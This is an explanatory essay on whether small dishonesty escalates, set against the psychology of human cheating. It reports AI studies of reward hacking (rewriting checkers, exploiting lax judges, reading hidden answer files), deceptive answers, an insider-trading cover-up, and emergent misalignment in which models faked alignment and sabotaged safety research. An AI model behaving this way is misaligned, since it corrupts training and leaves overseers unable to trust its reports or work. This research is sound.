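The cheating rate takes about 108 units to rise from 1% to 50%, and only 13 more to reach 90%. The advantage of cheating stays the same throughout, although the long period of almost no cheating followed by a rapid rise looks like a slippery slope. Growth is slow at first because the model rarely cheats, so the training program has few cheats to reward.

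If honesty earns more, R is negative and the model moves towards honesty under the same equation. Slow starts also occur in problems unrelated to lying. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a simple learner with three possible actions came close to the best policy within 100 updates from one starting point. When two of the starting probabilities, 5% and 1%, were swapped, it needed more than 7,000 updates just to get away from an inferior action.

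Many developers use a variant of the rule in which the model gives a group of answers to each prompt and each score is divided by the spread of scores in the group. *Rate or Fate* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the equation for this variant. With a grader that is always right, the exponents fall from 2 to 3/2. A grader that is always wrong produces the same curve in reverse, so cheating would take about 20 units to go from 1% to 50% and about 5 more to reach 90%.

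For graders in between, Rad and colleagues found that bad answers die out if the grader accepts a larger share of good answers than of bad ones, and take over if it accepts a smaller share. When they trained a model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as predicted. But a grader can reject most wrong answers and still accept one kind of fake every time. Training can then favor that fake over honest attempts that succeed only occasionally.

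### How well the calculation fits real training

The clearest demonstration of the curve doesn't involve dishonesty. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers asked a small model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at the start and in half of them after 18 training steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half, while "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% after 100 steps. In related runs with the word "silver", the hidden reward varied most between attempts when the word appeared in 34% to 58% of them, as the equation predicts, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%.

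Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested the idea on real flaws in graders. They trained a model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Some judges accepted non-answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers multiplied the frequency of each trick at the start of training by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model came to exploit a trick, the trick with the highest product took hold first. The time it took was roughly inversely proportional to that product, as the equation also implies for small p.

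A trick earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it became noticeably more common, so one rewarded cheat on its own does very little. Only 19 of the model's 174,760 original answers matched any of the 14 types of trick, and without further help it exploited none of them in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks by fine-tuning. In the equation, any starting rate above zero eventually grows, but this can take longer than the training run.

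A model can acquire that starting rate from examples of another model's cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and access to the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were cheats. The models still hardly ever cheated after fine-tuning, but once reinforcement learning began, Qwen2.5-7B came to cheat in 96.3% of its answers. Llama 3.1-8B was trained on the same examples, and its cheating rate stayed near zero.

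How quickly a model comes to cheat evidently depends on more than how often it cheats at the start. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when cheats came to make up at least half of a model's attempts. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeats of the same run. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned very slowly to cheat on coding problems unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

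One reason for the variation is that R depends on how often honest work is rewarded. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, models exploited the judge only on hard problems. When few attempts in a group earn a reward, dividing by the spread makes each reward count for more, and an accepted trick counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. Prime Intellect found something similar with the word "silver", which took over after 38 steps when the official task was almost impossible and after 77 when the model could steadily improve at it.

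A model may be changing even during a long period with little cheating. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score based on direct probes of what models had learned about the reward began to rise about 40 steps before sustained cheating did. This looks more like people learning that they won't be caught than like their guilt fading, since knowledge of the opportunity comes before regular use of it.

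### What would correspond to fading guilt

If guilt acts as a cost, c, it reduces the net gain from a lie:

dp/dt = η(R − c)p²(1 − p)²

When the reward R is 1 and the penalty c is 1.5, cheating declines. If repetition lowers c to 0.8, cheating starts to grow even though R is unchanged. Garrett's team suspected that something like this happened in the penny-jar experiment. For a model's cheating to grow in the same way, the penalty would have to weaken because the model had already cheated.

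An ordinary penalty for cheating does not weaken with repetition. A grader that deducts a point for the first faked test also deducts a point for the thousandth. The penalty may stop working if the model learns to hide its cheats from the grader, but the deduction for each cheat the grader catches stays the same.

Supervised fine-tuning does contain a signal that fades with repetition. When the training text contains a lie, the push on θ is proportional to 1 − p, where p is now the probability that the model gives to that lie. This factor is 0.9 when p is 10%, 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.01 when p is 99%. The effect is the opposite of neural adaptation, in which fading guilt would remove a restraint on lying, because the error signal that fades in fine-tuning is what was making the lie more likely.

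A closer match comes from a penalty that developers often add in reinforcement learning to keep a model near its original behaviour. It measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reference is usually a fixed copy of the model from before this stage of training. In the two-option example, the pull back towards the reference grows in proportion to the distance that θ has moved, and the model settles where

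θ = θ_ref + R ÷ β

Here β is the weight of the penalty and θ_ref is the reference model's value of θ. If the reference cheats 1% of the time and R ÷ β is 2, cheating rises to about 7% and stops. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a related result for group-based training, where, under mild assumptions, the rewarded behaviour converges to a fixed rate above the reference's. Moving further from a fixed reference therefore gets harder, which is the opposite of adaptation.

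Cheating can rise further if the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends doing so because the penalty may otherwise dominate training and leave little room for improvement. In the example, a model that has settled at 7% becomes its own reference, so cheating at that rate no longer incurs a penalty. The model then settles at about 36%, rising to 80% after a second reset and 97% after a third.

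This is the nearest thing in training to a person getting used to lying. But a person's response supposedly fades because they have lied, whereas a developer resets the reference on a schedule, whether or not the model has cheated. The comparison also rests only on the equations, and nobody appears to have tested it on dishonest behaviour. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failed training runs, warns that resetting the reference weakens the model's tie to its original abilities, and favours keeping the original reference fixed.

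The nearest experimental evidence suggests the opposite. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reference resets were associated with more accurate rewards and better results on a summarisation task. They argue that exploits tend to occur where a slight change in the answer changes the reward a lot, and that resets steer training towards answers whose reward is less sensitive to such changes. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same exploitable grader, resetting the reference for only one, and compare how often they cheat.

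### From mild cheating to serious cheating

So far only the frequency of cheating has grown. Reward can also make cheats more serious if serious ones are rewarded more. A more worrying possibility is that rewarding mild cheats makes serious ones more likely, because both depend on the same weights.

Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They first rewarded a model for flattering users' political views, and later trained it on tasks in which it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then tested whether the model would rewrite the code that calculated its own reward, which they had never trained it to do. It did, but in well under 1% of trials. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the results as "a clear pattern of escalation".

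Because the rate was low, the result shows that such transfer is possible but is weak evidence that models readily escalate from small cheats to larger ones. A model further along the curriculum had also received more reward for gaming its tasks, so the effect may come from the amount of practice regardless of the order of the tasks. No published experiment appears to have separated the two by giving a second model the same tasks in random order. Anthropic has since reported broader misbehaviour in models that learned to cheat in its production coding environments, but that too is evidence about what cheating leads to, not about the effect of gradual steps.

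The closest recent evidence on gradual training comes from Deng and colleagues, who compared different orders for the same programming problems. A model that got the easy problems first began cheating widely earlier than it did under many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because an easy-first order leaves the hard problems until the end, when correct answers are rare and compete little with any cheats the model has found. The result only superficially resembles the finding by Welsh's team that people cheated more when temptation grew in small steps. Deng and colleagues also used a simulator to help choose four orders, which delayed widespread cheating by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones.

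A model can also learn a quite specific way of cheating. In the puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, the model that had seen examples of cheating almost always rewrote the checking function. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach and never modified the checking function.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on longer tasks, such as analysing logs or building a data pipeline, that offered shortcuts along the way. The most informative pair was DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).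 R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

We would expect a gap of that size if reinforcement learning had rewarded some cheats. However, Thaman acknowledges that the two models' later training differed in more than one way, and nobody recorded which of R1-Zero's cheats were rewarded in training. The comparison shows that a model trained mostly by reinforcement learning cheated more than a related model, but it does not show whether early cheats led to later ones.

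Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, and cheating rose sharply at a length of five. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first one whose result the model cannot check for itself, so the rise may not be escalation within a job. Longer chains also offer more chances to cheat. Even if the chance of cheating stayed at 2% per step, 13% of seven-step chains would contain a cheat.

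Difficulty mattered here as well. When Thaman made honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, R1-Zero's cheating rate rose to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%. The second change is too small to be reliable alone, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder versions.

### Escalation within one conversation

Within one conversation, an earlier lie can affect later answers only through the context. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the full record of earlier games in context. The answer was in a hidden file. Models often played several games before opening it, but once they had, they almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive".

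A simpler explanation is that the model also learned from the record where the file was and that reading it worked, so it could repeat the cheat without having become more inclined to cheat. The runs with a first cheat may also have been those in which the model was more inclined to cheat from the start. An experimenter could put the file's location into the record of a model that has never opened the file. If that model cheats as often as one that has, the earlier cheating had no effect beyond showing the model how to cheat.

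A model can also defend an early mistake with false statements that it would not otherwise make, as Zhang and colleagues described in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). Asked whether a number is prime, a model might wrongly answer "no" at once and then invent factors to support the answer. The models could often recognize such claims as false when asked about them separately. A model gains nothing by making these claims, but one trained to continue text will tend to supply them because text that begins with "no" usually continues with reasons for "no".

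Later work suggests that models can say they would defend a false answer without rating it as true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked three models how likely their answers were to be correct and how firmly they could defend them. For deceptive answers, the models could report more willingness to defend the answer than belief that it was correct. Their belief stayed low when the same model rated the answer in a new conversation, without the instruction that had produced it. The models resemble the continuous cheaters in the dots task, who also knew that their answers were inaccurate. But these are the models' own reports, and the study did not test whether a model would keep to its answer when challenged.

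In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied when a model becomes likely to deceive by examining the reasoning that four models wrote before they answered. The five settings included a card game, used-car sales and a job negotiation, and in each, deception was profitable but the prompt never asked for it. The researchers cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, let the model continue 50 times and counted how many continuations ended in deception. For example, if 10 of 50 continuations end in deception without a certain sentence and 35 of 50 do once it is included, that sentence has raised the chance of deception from 20% to 70%.

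Merrill and Srivastava counted any rise of more than 30 percentage points in the chance of deception as a point of commitment. Depending on the model, 16.0% to 58.2% of deceptive traces contained one, on average about 60% of the way through the reasoning. In the other deceptive traces, the chance of deception rose in smaller steps or was already high. Honest traces contained similar jumps towards honesty.

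Comparing the same reasoning with and without one sentence gives good evidence of what that sentence causes. But the method usually finds a decision to deceive rather than a small lie that leads to a larger one. The jumps resemble the change of rule that best explains the dots task, but they happen within a single answer instead of over a whole session.

Asking the model afterwards when it decided is no substitute for this method. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which a model secretly picks a number from 1 to 10, replies only "done", and reveals the number several turns later. If an experimenter repeats the game with the randomness in the model's word choice switched off until the final answer, every game is identical up to that point. A model that then says 7 in one game and 3 in another cannot have picked either number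 beforehand. When asked about an earlier choice or the reasons for it, a model may likewise make up its answer on the spot.

The same caution applies to a well-known experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its boss. The experiment does not by itself show that the trade led to the lie. Shkolnikov notes that the researchers had supplied the role and the pressure to perform, and that the model wrote its report from text that included the trade. Shkolnikov proposes comparing false denials of a trade, which protect the gains, with false admissions, which bring no benefit. A model that favours only false denials is responding to the advantage of misleading its boss, whereas one that favours both is merely unreliable.

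## How people cheat and still think themselves honest

Many people who cheat in these experiments take less than they could, even though the largest lies would usually go unpunished. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people hold back because they want to keep seeing themselves as honest. Their theory, called self-concept maintenance, implies that small dishonesty should tend to stay small rather than escalate.

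### Money against self-image

Mazar, Amir and Ariely suggested that people protect their self-image by avoiding thoughts of their moral standards while they cheat, or by classifying the act as something milder than cheating. Both are easier when the act is small. Someone who claims one extra matrix can tell themselves that they had nearly solved it, but they can't plausibly say the same about ten.

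We can write this as a simple choice. Suppose a person claims x matrices that they did not solve. Each pays w dollars, and the person can explain away the first k of them. Beyond k, the damage to self-image (also counted in dollars) grows with the square of the excess, at a rate c:

net benefit = w × x − c × (x − k)², where the second term is zero if x is k or less

Take w = $1, k = 2 and c = 0.25, for someone who left 15 matrices unsolved.

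| False claims | Money gained | Cost to self-image | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| 4 | $4 | $1 | $3 |
| 6 | $6 | $4 | $2 |
| 15 | $15 | $42.25 | −$27.25 |

The best choice is x = k + w ÷ 2c, which is 4. Doubling the pay raises it only to 6 of a possible 15. This result depends on discomfort rising faster than the gain. If each false claim caused a fixed 60 cents of discomfort, this person would make all 15, and if each caused $1.20, they would make none.

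An experimenter could also use the formula to test the theory. A reminder of moral standards should make cheating harder to explain away. If k falls from 2 to 0, the best choice falls from 4 false claims to 2. A good excuse should make cheating easier to explain away, and if k rises to 5, the best choice rises to 7.

### The Ten Commandments experiment

The 2008 paper's first experiment tested whether a moral reminder affects cheating. Its 229 participants wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school, then worked on 20 matrices. Half of them tore out the page of matrices and kept it, so nobody could check how many they had solved.

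| What participants recalled | Average claimed when they could cheat | Average solved when they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Ten books | 4.22 | 3.06 |
| Ten Commandments | 2.77 | 3.12 |

People who could cheat claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer matrices after recalling the Ten Commandments, and the reminder appeared to eliminate cheating. However, they had little to gain by cheating. Only two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 per matrix, so each additional false claim was worth about nine cents on average.

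Ten years later, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people, following a plan that the original authors had approved. The main analysis covered the 4,674 people in the 19 laboratories that met the preset conditions or had received an exception. Among people who could cheat, those who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more matrices than those who recalled books (95% interval −0.09 to 0.31). This difference is close to zero and in the opposite direction to the original effect. The lower end of the interval is a reduction of about a tenth of a matrix, compared with 1.45 in the original study.

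The argument that reminders work only on certain people is hard to defend, because results varied between laboratories no more than would be expected by chance. Laboratories with more religious participants also did not show a significantly different effect.

The replication also raised doubts about how much people had cheated in the original experiment. That experiment compared the number of matrices one group claimed to have solved with the number the experimenters could verify for the other group, but honest people also miscount, and some fail to circle the numbers they found. When Verschuere and colleagues compared claims with claims, people who had recalled books claimed only 0.15 more matrices if they could cheat than if they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original method gave 0.56 across all 25 laboratories. Some of what Mazar, Amir and Ariely counted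 as cheating may therefore have been a difference in measurement. Participants also timed themselves, so people in either group could cheat by working past the four-minute limit.

The replication refutes the claim that recalling the Ten Commandments substantially reduces cheating on this task. It is a weaker test of the theory as a whole, because participants hardly cheated, which left little for a reminder to reduce. For the same reason, it provides little evidence on whether people who cheat hold back from the largest lie. Verschuere and colleagues recommend that future tests use tasks in which cheating is unambiguous and try non-religious reminders, such as an honour pledge. Most of the evidence for partial lying comes from dice and similar games.

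### Why some liars stop short of the maximum

The distribution of claims is better evidence of partial lying than the average, because a small average overstatement can come from a few maximal lies as easily as from many small ones. If every liar claimed the best outcome, people would report no other outcome more often than expected by chance, so an excess of second-best claims shows that some liars claim less than they could. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) used such patterns in *Lies in disguise* to estimate that 39% of people new to the task were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as possible. The remaining 40% or so would improve on a bad roll without always claiming the best one.

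Partial lying is not universal, though. In the two experiments of *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017), participants reported a position, and different positions paid different amounts. Very few reported the position next to the true one. Those who lied almost always chose one further away that paid more than its neighbours or more than any other. A significant share of participants told the truth without first finding out what it would pay, so they cannot have weighed that payment against their self-image as the formula assumes.

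When people do lie partially, self-image is only one possible cause. They may dislike saying false things, and dislike it more the further they depart from the truth. This dislike would produce the same modest claims as the formula above, even if people had no concern about what kind of person they are.

Another possibility is that people want to appear honest to others. *Lies in Disguise* (2016), a theoretical paper that shares its main title with Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's, assumes that people suffer in proportion to how much others think they have cheated. Imagine that a die pays its number in dollars and that half of the people who claim a six rolled a one. An observer who knows this will suspect the average claimant of exaggerating by 2.5. If only one in six of those who claim a four rolled a one, the suspected exaggeration is 0.5. For someone who minds each point of suspicion as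 much as losing a dollar, claiming a six is worth $6 − $2.50 = $3.50 and claiming a four is worth $4 − $0.50 = $3.50. Because the two claims are worth the same, some people who rolled a one would claim a six and others a four. The model can account for honest reports, partial lies and maximal lies together.

The three explanations can be separated by changing what others know, how plausible the best outcome is, or what the liar can tell themselves.

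| What holds people back | The experimenter can see the true outcome | The best outcome becomes rarer | The liar has a private excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of lying | No change | No change | No change |
| Wish to appear honest | Fewer partial lies | More partial lies | No change |
| Self-image | No change | No change | More lying |

The first column follows because a partial lie disguises cheating only if the observer is uncertain about the true draw. Once the experimenter can see that someone drew a one, claiming a four no longer looks honest. The liar knows the true draw whether or not the experimenter sees it, so self-image alone gives no reason to behave differently.

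In Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, participants drew a number at random and could report any number for money. The maximum was the most common lie, but more people lied partially, by inflating their number to less than the maximum, when the experimenter could not see the true number. Partial lying also increased when the maximum was less likely to be drawn. Both results suggest that people want to appear honest to others, but they don't rule out that people also care about their self-image.

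Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond reached a similar conclusion in 2019, after comparing a wide range of explanations with the 90 studies in their review and their own new experiments. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and his co-authors attributed this mainly to a preference for being honest and a preference for being seen as honest. The preference for being honest might come from an aversion to lying itself or from a concern for self-image. We usually can't tell which from a die roll, because both depend on what the liar knows.

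Reputation and self-image may also be hard to separate in principle. In *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016) argue that people evolved to care about both because others choose partners who seem trustworthy. They propose that people judge their own conduct much as a wary potential partner would, which lets them cheat a little and still approve of themselves. If so, a person alone in a room may behave as if someone were watching. The proposal explains why people could have both motives, but the cheating experiments they draw on do not directly test this evolutionary hypothesis.

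### Excuses and moral disengagement

The third column of the table concerns justifications. An excuse can change how people see their own act even if nobody else hears it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called such reasoning moral disengagement. In his theory, people normally hold back from wrongdoing because they expect to reproach themselves for it. They can avoid that self-reproach for a particular act by giving it a milder name, comparing it with something worse, claiming that it serves a good cause or playing down the harm. They can also place responsibility on a superior or a group, or blame or dehumanise the victim.

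An employee who pads an expense claim might tell themselves that they are "rounding up", that the managers take far more, and that the company will never miss the money. These excuses don't change the amount taken or the chance of being caught, but in the formula each one increases k, the amount that the employee can explain away.

In their theory of self-concept maintenance, Mazar, Amir and Ariely emphasised that excuses become less convincing as cheating grows. Bandura wanted his theory to explain serious harm as well, including violence by people who considered themselves decent. A person who believes that a cause justifies deception may have no reason to stop at a small lie. Whether excuses limit dishonesty or help it grow therefore depends on whether they work only for small acts.

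Another experiment in the 2008 paper tested whether people cheat more when they can more easily think of it as something other than cheating. Some participants claimed money directly for each matrix they said they had solved. Others claimed plastic tokens, then exchanged them for the same money a few steps away. People who could not cheat solved 3.5 matrices on average. Those paid in cash claimed 6.2, and those paid in tokens claimed 9.4. Mazar, Amir and Ariely argued that taking a token feels less like stealing than taking money does. The comparison between tokens and cash avoids the measurement problem in the Ten Commandments experiment, because both figures are claimed scores.

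This result needs confirmation. The paper carries the expression of concern mentioned earlier, and FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only one replication of it, the failed test of the Ten Commandments, and none for the tokens. In Wu's experiments on pay, students lied more over time if they had not received an extra fee, which gives some independent support to the idea that a grievance can serve as an excuse. But those students may just have wanted the money more, without needing to justify the lies to themselves.

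If people had to think of a justification before they could cheat, rushing them should make them more honest. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer reported in 2012 that rushed people cheated more, in two studies with 72 people each, and took this as a sign that cheating comes naturally and honesty takes effort. However, *Does Honesty Require Time?* describes two preregistered replications of one of those studies, with 428 and 297 people, in which time pressure did not increase cheating. The correlations between time pressure and cheating were 0.05 and 0.03. The data were about 16 times as likely under no effect as under an effect in the first replication, and nearly 10 times as likely in the second. These results don't support the view that honesty requires more time, nor do they show the drop in cheating we would expect if people needed time to prepare excuses. People may have excuses ready, or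 they may come up with them afterwards, as the continuous cheaters in Welsh's experiments may have done.

### Inferring one's character from one's acts

According to self-concept maintenance theory, people protect their self-image from their own behaviour. In self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s, behaviour helps to create that self-image. Bem proposed that people who are unsure of their own attitudes infer them much as an observer would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. For example, someone who notices that they have given to charity three times this year may conclude that they are generous.

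Applied to cheating, this theory predicts that dishonesty will spread from one act to quite different ones. A student who copies homework may conclude "I'm someone who cheats" and then have less of an honest self-image to protect when filling in a tax return. A poorer self-image would lower c in the formula. If c falls from 0.25 to 0.10 and everything else stays the same, the best choice rises from 4 false claims to 7. Self-concept maintenance instead predicts that people will keep their dishonesty from spreading. The student explains away the copying, still feels honest, and fills in the tax return with c unchanged.

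Small or excusable cheating might leave a person's self-image alone, while a freely chosen act with no excuse might change it. Bem held that behaviour is informative about a person only when outside pressure does not already explain it. A clerk who falsifies a record because a manager ordered it has less reason to infer a dishonest character than one who did it unprompted. Inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour during a model's training, raises a similar question about AI.

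People can also draw the wrong conclusion from their own cheating. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015), 71 people took four short general knowledge tests and were paid for each correct answer. One group had an answer key at the bottom of the first test, with instructions that they could check their answers but should do their own work. That group scored 7.89 out of 10, and the group without a key scored 4.51.

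Before each later test, everyone looked over the questions, could see that there was no answer key, and predicted their score.

| Group | Test 2: predicted / scored | Test 3: predicted / scored | Test 4: predicted / scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the key on test 1 | 6.28 / 4.94 | 5.72 / 5.06 | 5.53 / 5.11 |
| Never had a key | 5.46 / 5.00 | 5.06 / 4.77 | 5.03 / 4.86 |

People who had used the answer key seem to have credited part of their high score to their own knowledge. Their overestimates shrank as real scores came in, but in a second experiment with 148 people, participants made the same mistake again after another chance to cheat.

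Cheating may account for only about 0.9 of the 1.34 points by which the group with the answer key overestimated its second score, because the group without a key also overestimated, by 0.46. Those with the key predicted less than the 7.89 they had just scored, which suggests that they partly allowed for its help. They may have started from their latest score and adjusted too little. Because Gino and Ariely are both co-authors, replication by others would be especially valuable.

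If the interpretation is right, it complicates Bem's theory. Chance and colleagues described the experiment and its results to 65 outsiders, and 86% of them used words such as "cheating", "dishonest" or "unethical" for the people who had the key. The participants themselves were apparently more willing to infer that they were clever than that they were dishonest. People may learn about themselves from their own acts but prefer flattering conclusions. If so, cheating once need not make them think of themselves as cheats.

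Reeck and Ariely's continuous cheaters judged themselves less favorably, at least in rating their answers as unethical. But judging an answer unethical is different from deciding that one is a dishonest person. To test the two theories against each other, an experimenter could measure how honest people think they are before and after a first chance to cheat, then give them an unrelated chance, such as lying to another player. Only some people would get an excuse for the first cheat. If self-perception spreads dishonesty, those without an excuse should think less of their own honesty afterwards and lie more to the other player.

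## How narrow training in dishonesty changes a model's general character

It is hard to test whether a person's dishonesty in one matter spreads to unrelated ones. Testing this in a language model is much easier, because researchers can train it on a single kind of misconduct and then ask it about something else. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to praise dictators, recommend crimes and lie about facts. They called this broad bad behaviour after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

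### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for help with Python code by supplying code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, without any warning. The team then asked the model open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another model grade the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure better reflects how far the behaviour spread, because nobody picked those 48 questions for their results.

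Betley's team also used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The team concluded that the misalignment depended on the intention the code implied. An assistant seems malicious when it slips a flaw into someone's program, but not when it supplies a flawed example for a class.

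The teaching control has held up less well than the secure one. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* and again found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when they worded the questions like the teaching requests. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. Nadaf tried both datasets on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found that 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. These rates are too low to overturn the original result, but they show that it depends on the model and on the wording of the questions.

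Training data other than flawed code has this effect too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote sets of 6,000 questions on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When a user wanted money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect can't simply come from fine-tuning wearing away safety training.

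Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers. It became misaligned as well, although it had no dishonest author to imitate.

### From wrong answers to deception

Most of these tests measured malice or harmful advice, and a model can give harmful advice without lying. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested for dishonesty directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on answers about code, maths or medicine. Each dataset had a correct, a subtly wrong and a severely wrong version.

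They then used two tests that compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. In MASK, a model might first acknowledge that a product is under investigation for harmful substances, then have to answer a customer while playing the seller. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its earlier answer. In DeceptionBench, the model also writes out its reasoning. It counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with its neutral answer but the final response does not.

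Before fine-tuning, Llama's deception rate on DeceptionBench was 26.94%. After fine-tuning, the rates were as follows.

| Subject | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.67% | 31.61% | 26.79% |
| Maths | 24.00% | 24.29% | 31.07% |
| Medicine | 22.16% | 29.38% | 34.46% |

The largest gap is in medicine. According to the category scores, 61 of 177 responses (34.46%) were deceptive after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, compared with 39 of 176 (22.16%) after correct advice. Chance would rarely produce such a difference in a single comparison. But part of the gap arose because correct advice lowered the rate from its original 26.94%. Incorrect advice raised it by 7.5 points, which could be chance with so few cases. Fine-tuning on severely wrong code left the rate unchanged, and subtly wrong maths had little more effect than correct maths.

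Honesty fell more on MASK. On questions where the model had received the relevant facts, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct maths and 34.3 after training on wrong maths. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 after correct advice and 38.0 after wrong advice. On questions that invited disinformation, the score was 71.2 after training on correct code and 36.8 after training on insecure code, but training on wrong maths raised the score on these questions.

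MASK scores may reflect something other than lying, though. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such tests often give a model a fictional role that calls for deception. A model that plays the role may just be following instructions, and the prompt may even change what it treats as true. Hu's fine-tuned models may therefore have become more willing to play a dishonest role, which would be a less sinister change in behaviour than becoming more willing to lie.

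Hu and colleagues also mixed small amounts of wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data. With 1% wrong advice, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 25% lower for honesty on MASK than it had originally, and Llama scored 8% lower. On DeceptionBench, Qwen's deception rate rose steadily, from 18.89% with no wrong advice to 22.78% with 2% and 26.26% with 20%. Llama's rate went up and down, from 25.70% with no wrong advice to 21.11% with 5%, 30.56% with 30% and 26.70% with 50%. The evidence that a small amount of bad data makes a model dishonest is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama. General ability hardly changed in either model, so a developer who tested only that would have missed any loss of honesty.

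In a final experiment, Llama played a therapist, and other models played clients in 50 scenarios, such as a recovering alcoholic with an urge to drink. Some of the clients had biased views of their situation. The clients rated the conversations, and Hu and colleagues trained Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated ones. Its deception rate was then 27.93% when no clients were biased, 30.51% when 10% were, 28.84% when 20% were and 36.52% when all of them were. The increase at 10%, which Hu and colleagues emphasise, amounts to about five responses on the test. The evidence that biased approval makes a model more deceptive comes mainly from the runs where at least half the clients were biased. A second training method, which also used the worst-rated conversations as examples to avoid, produced a smaller rise, to 32.17% when all clients were biased.

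### From cheating on code to other misconduct

Developers sometimes accidentally reward models for cheating during training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to fake a passing test, either in its prompt or through invented documents in its training data, and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic really uses. The model learned to cheat. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, none of which the coding tasks had rewarded.

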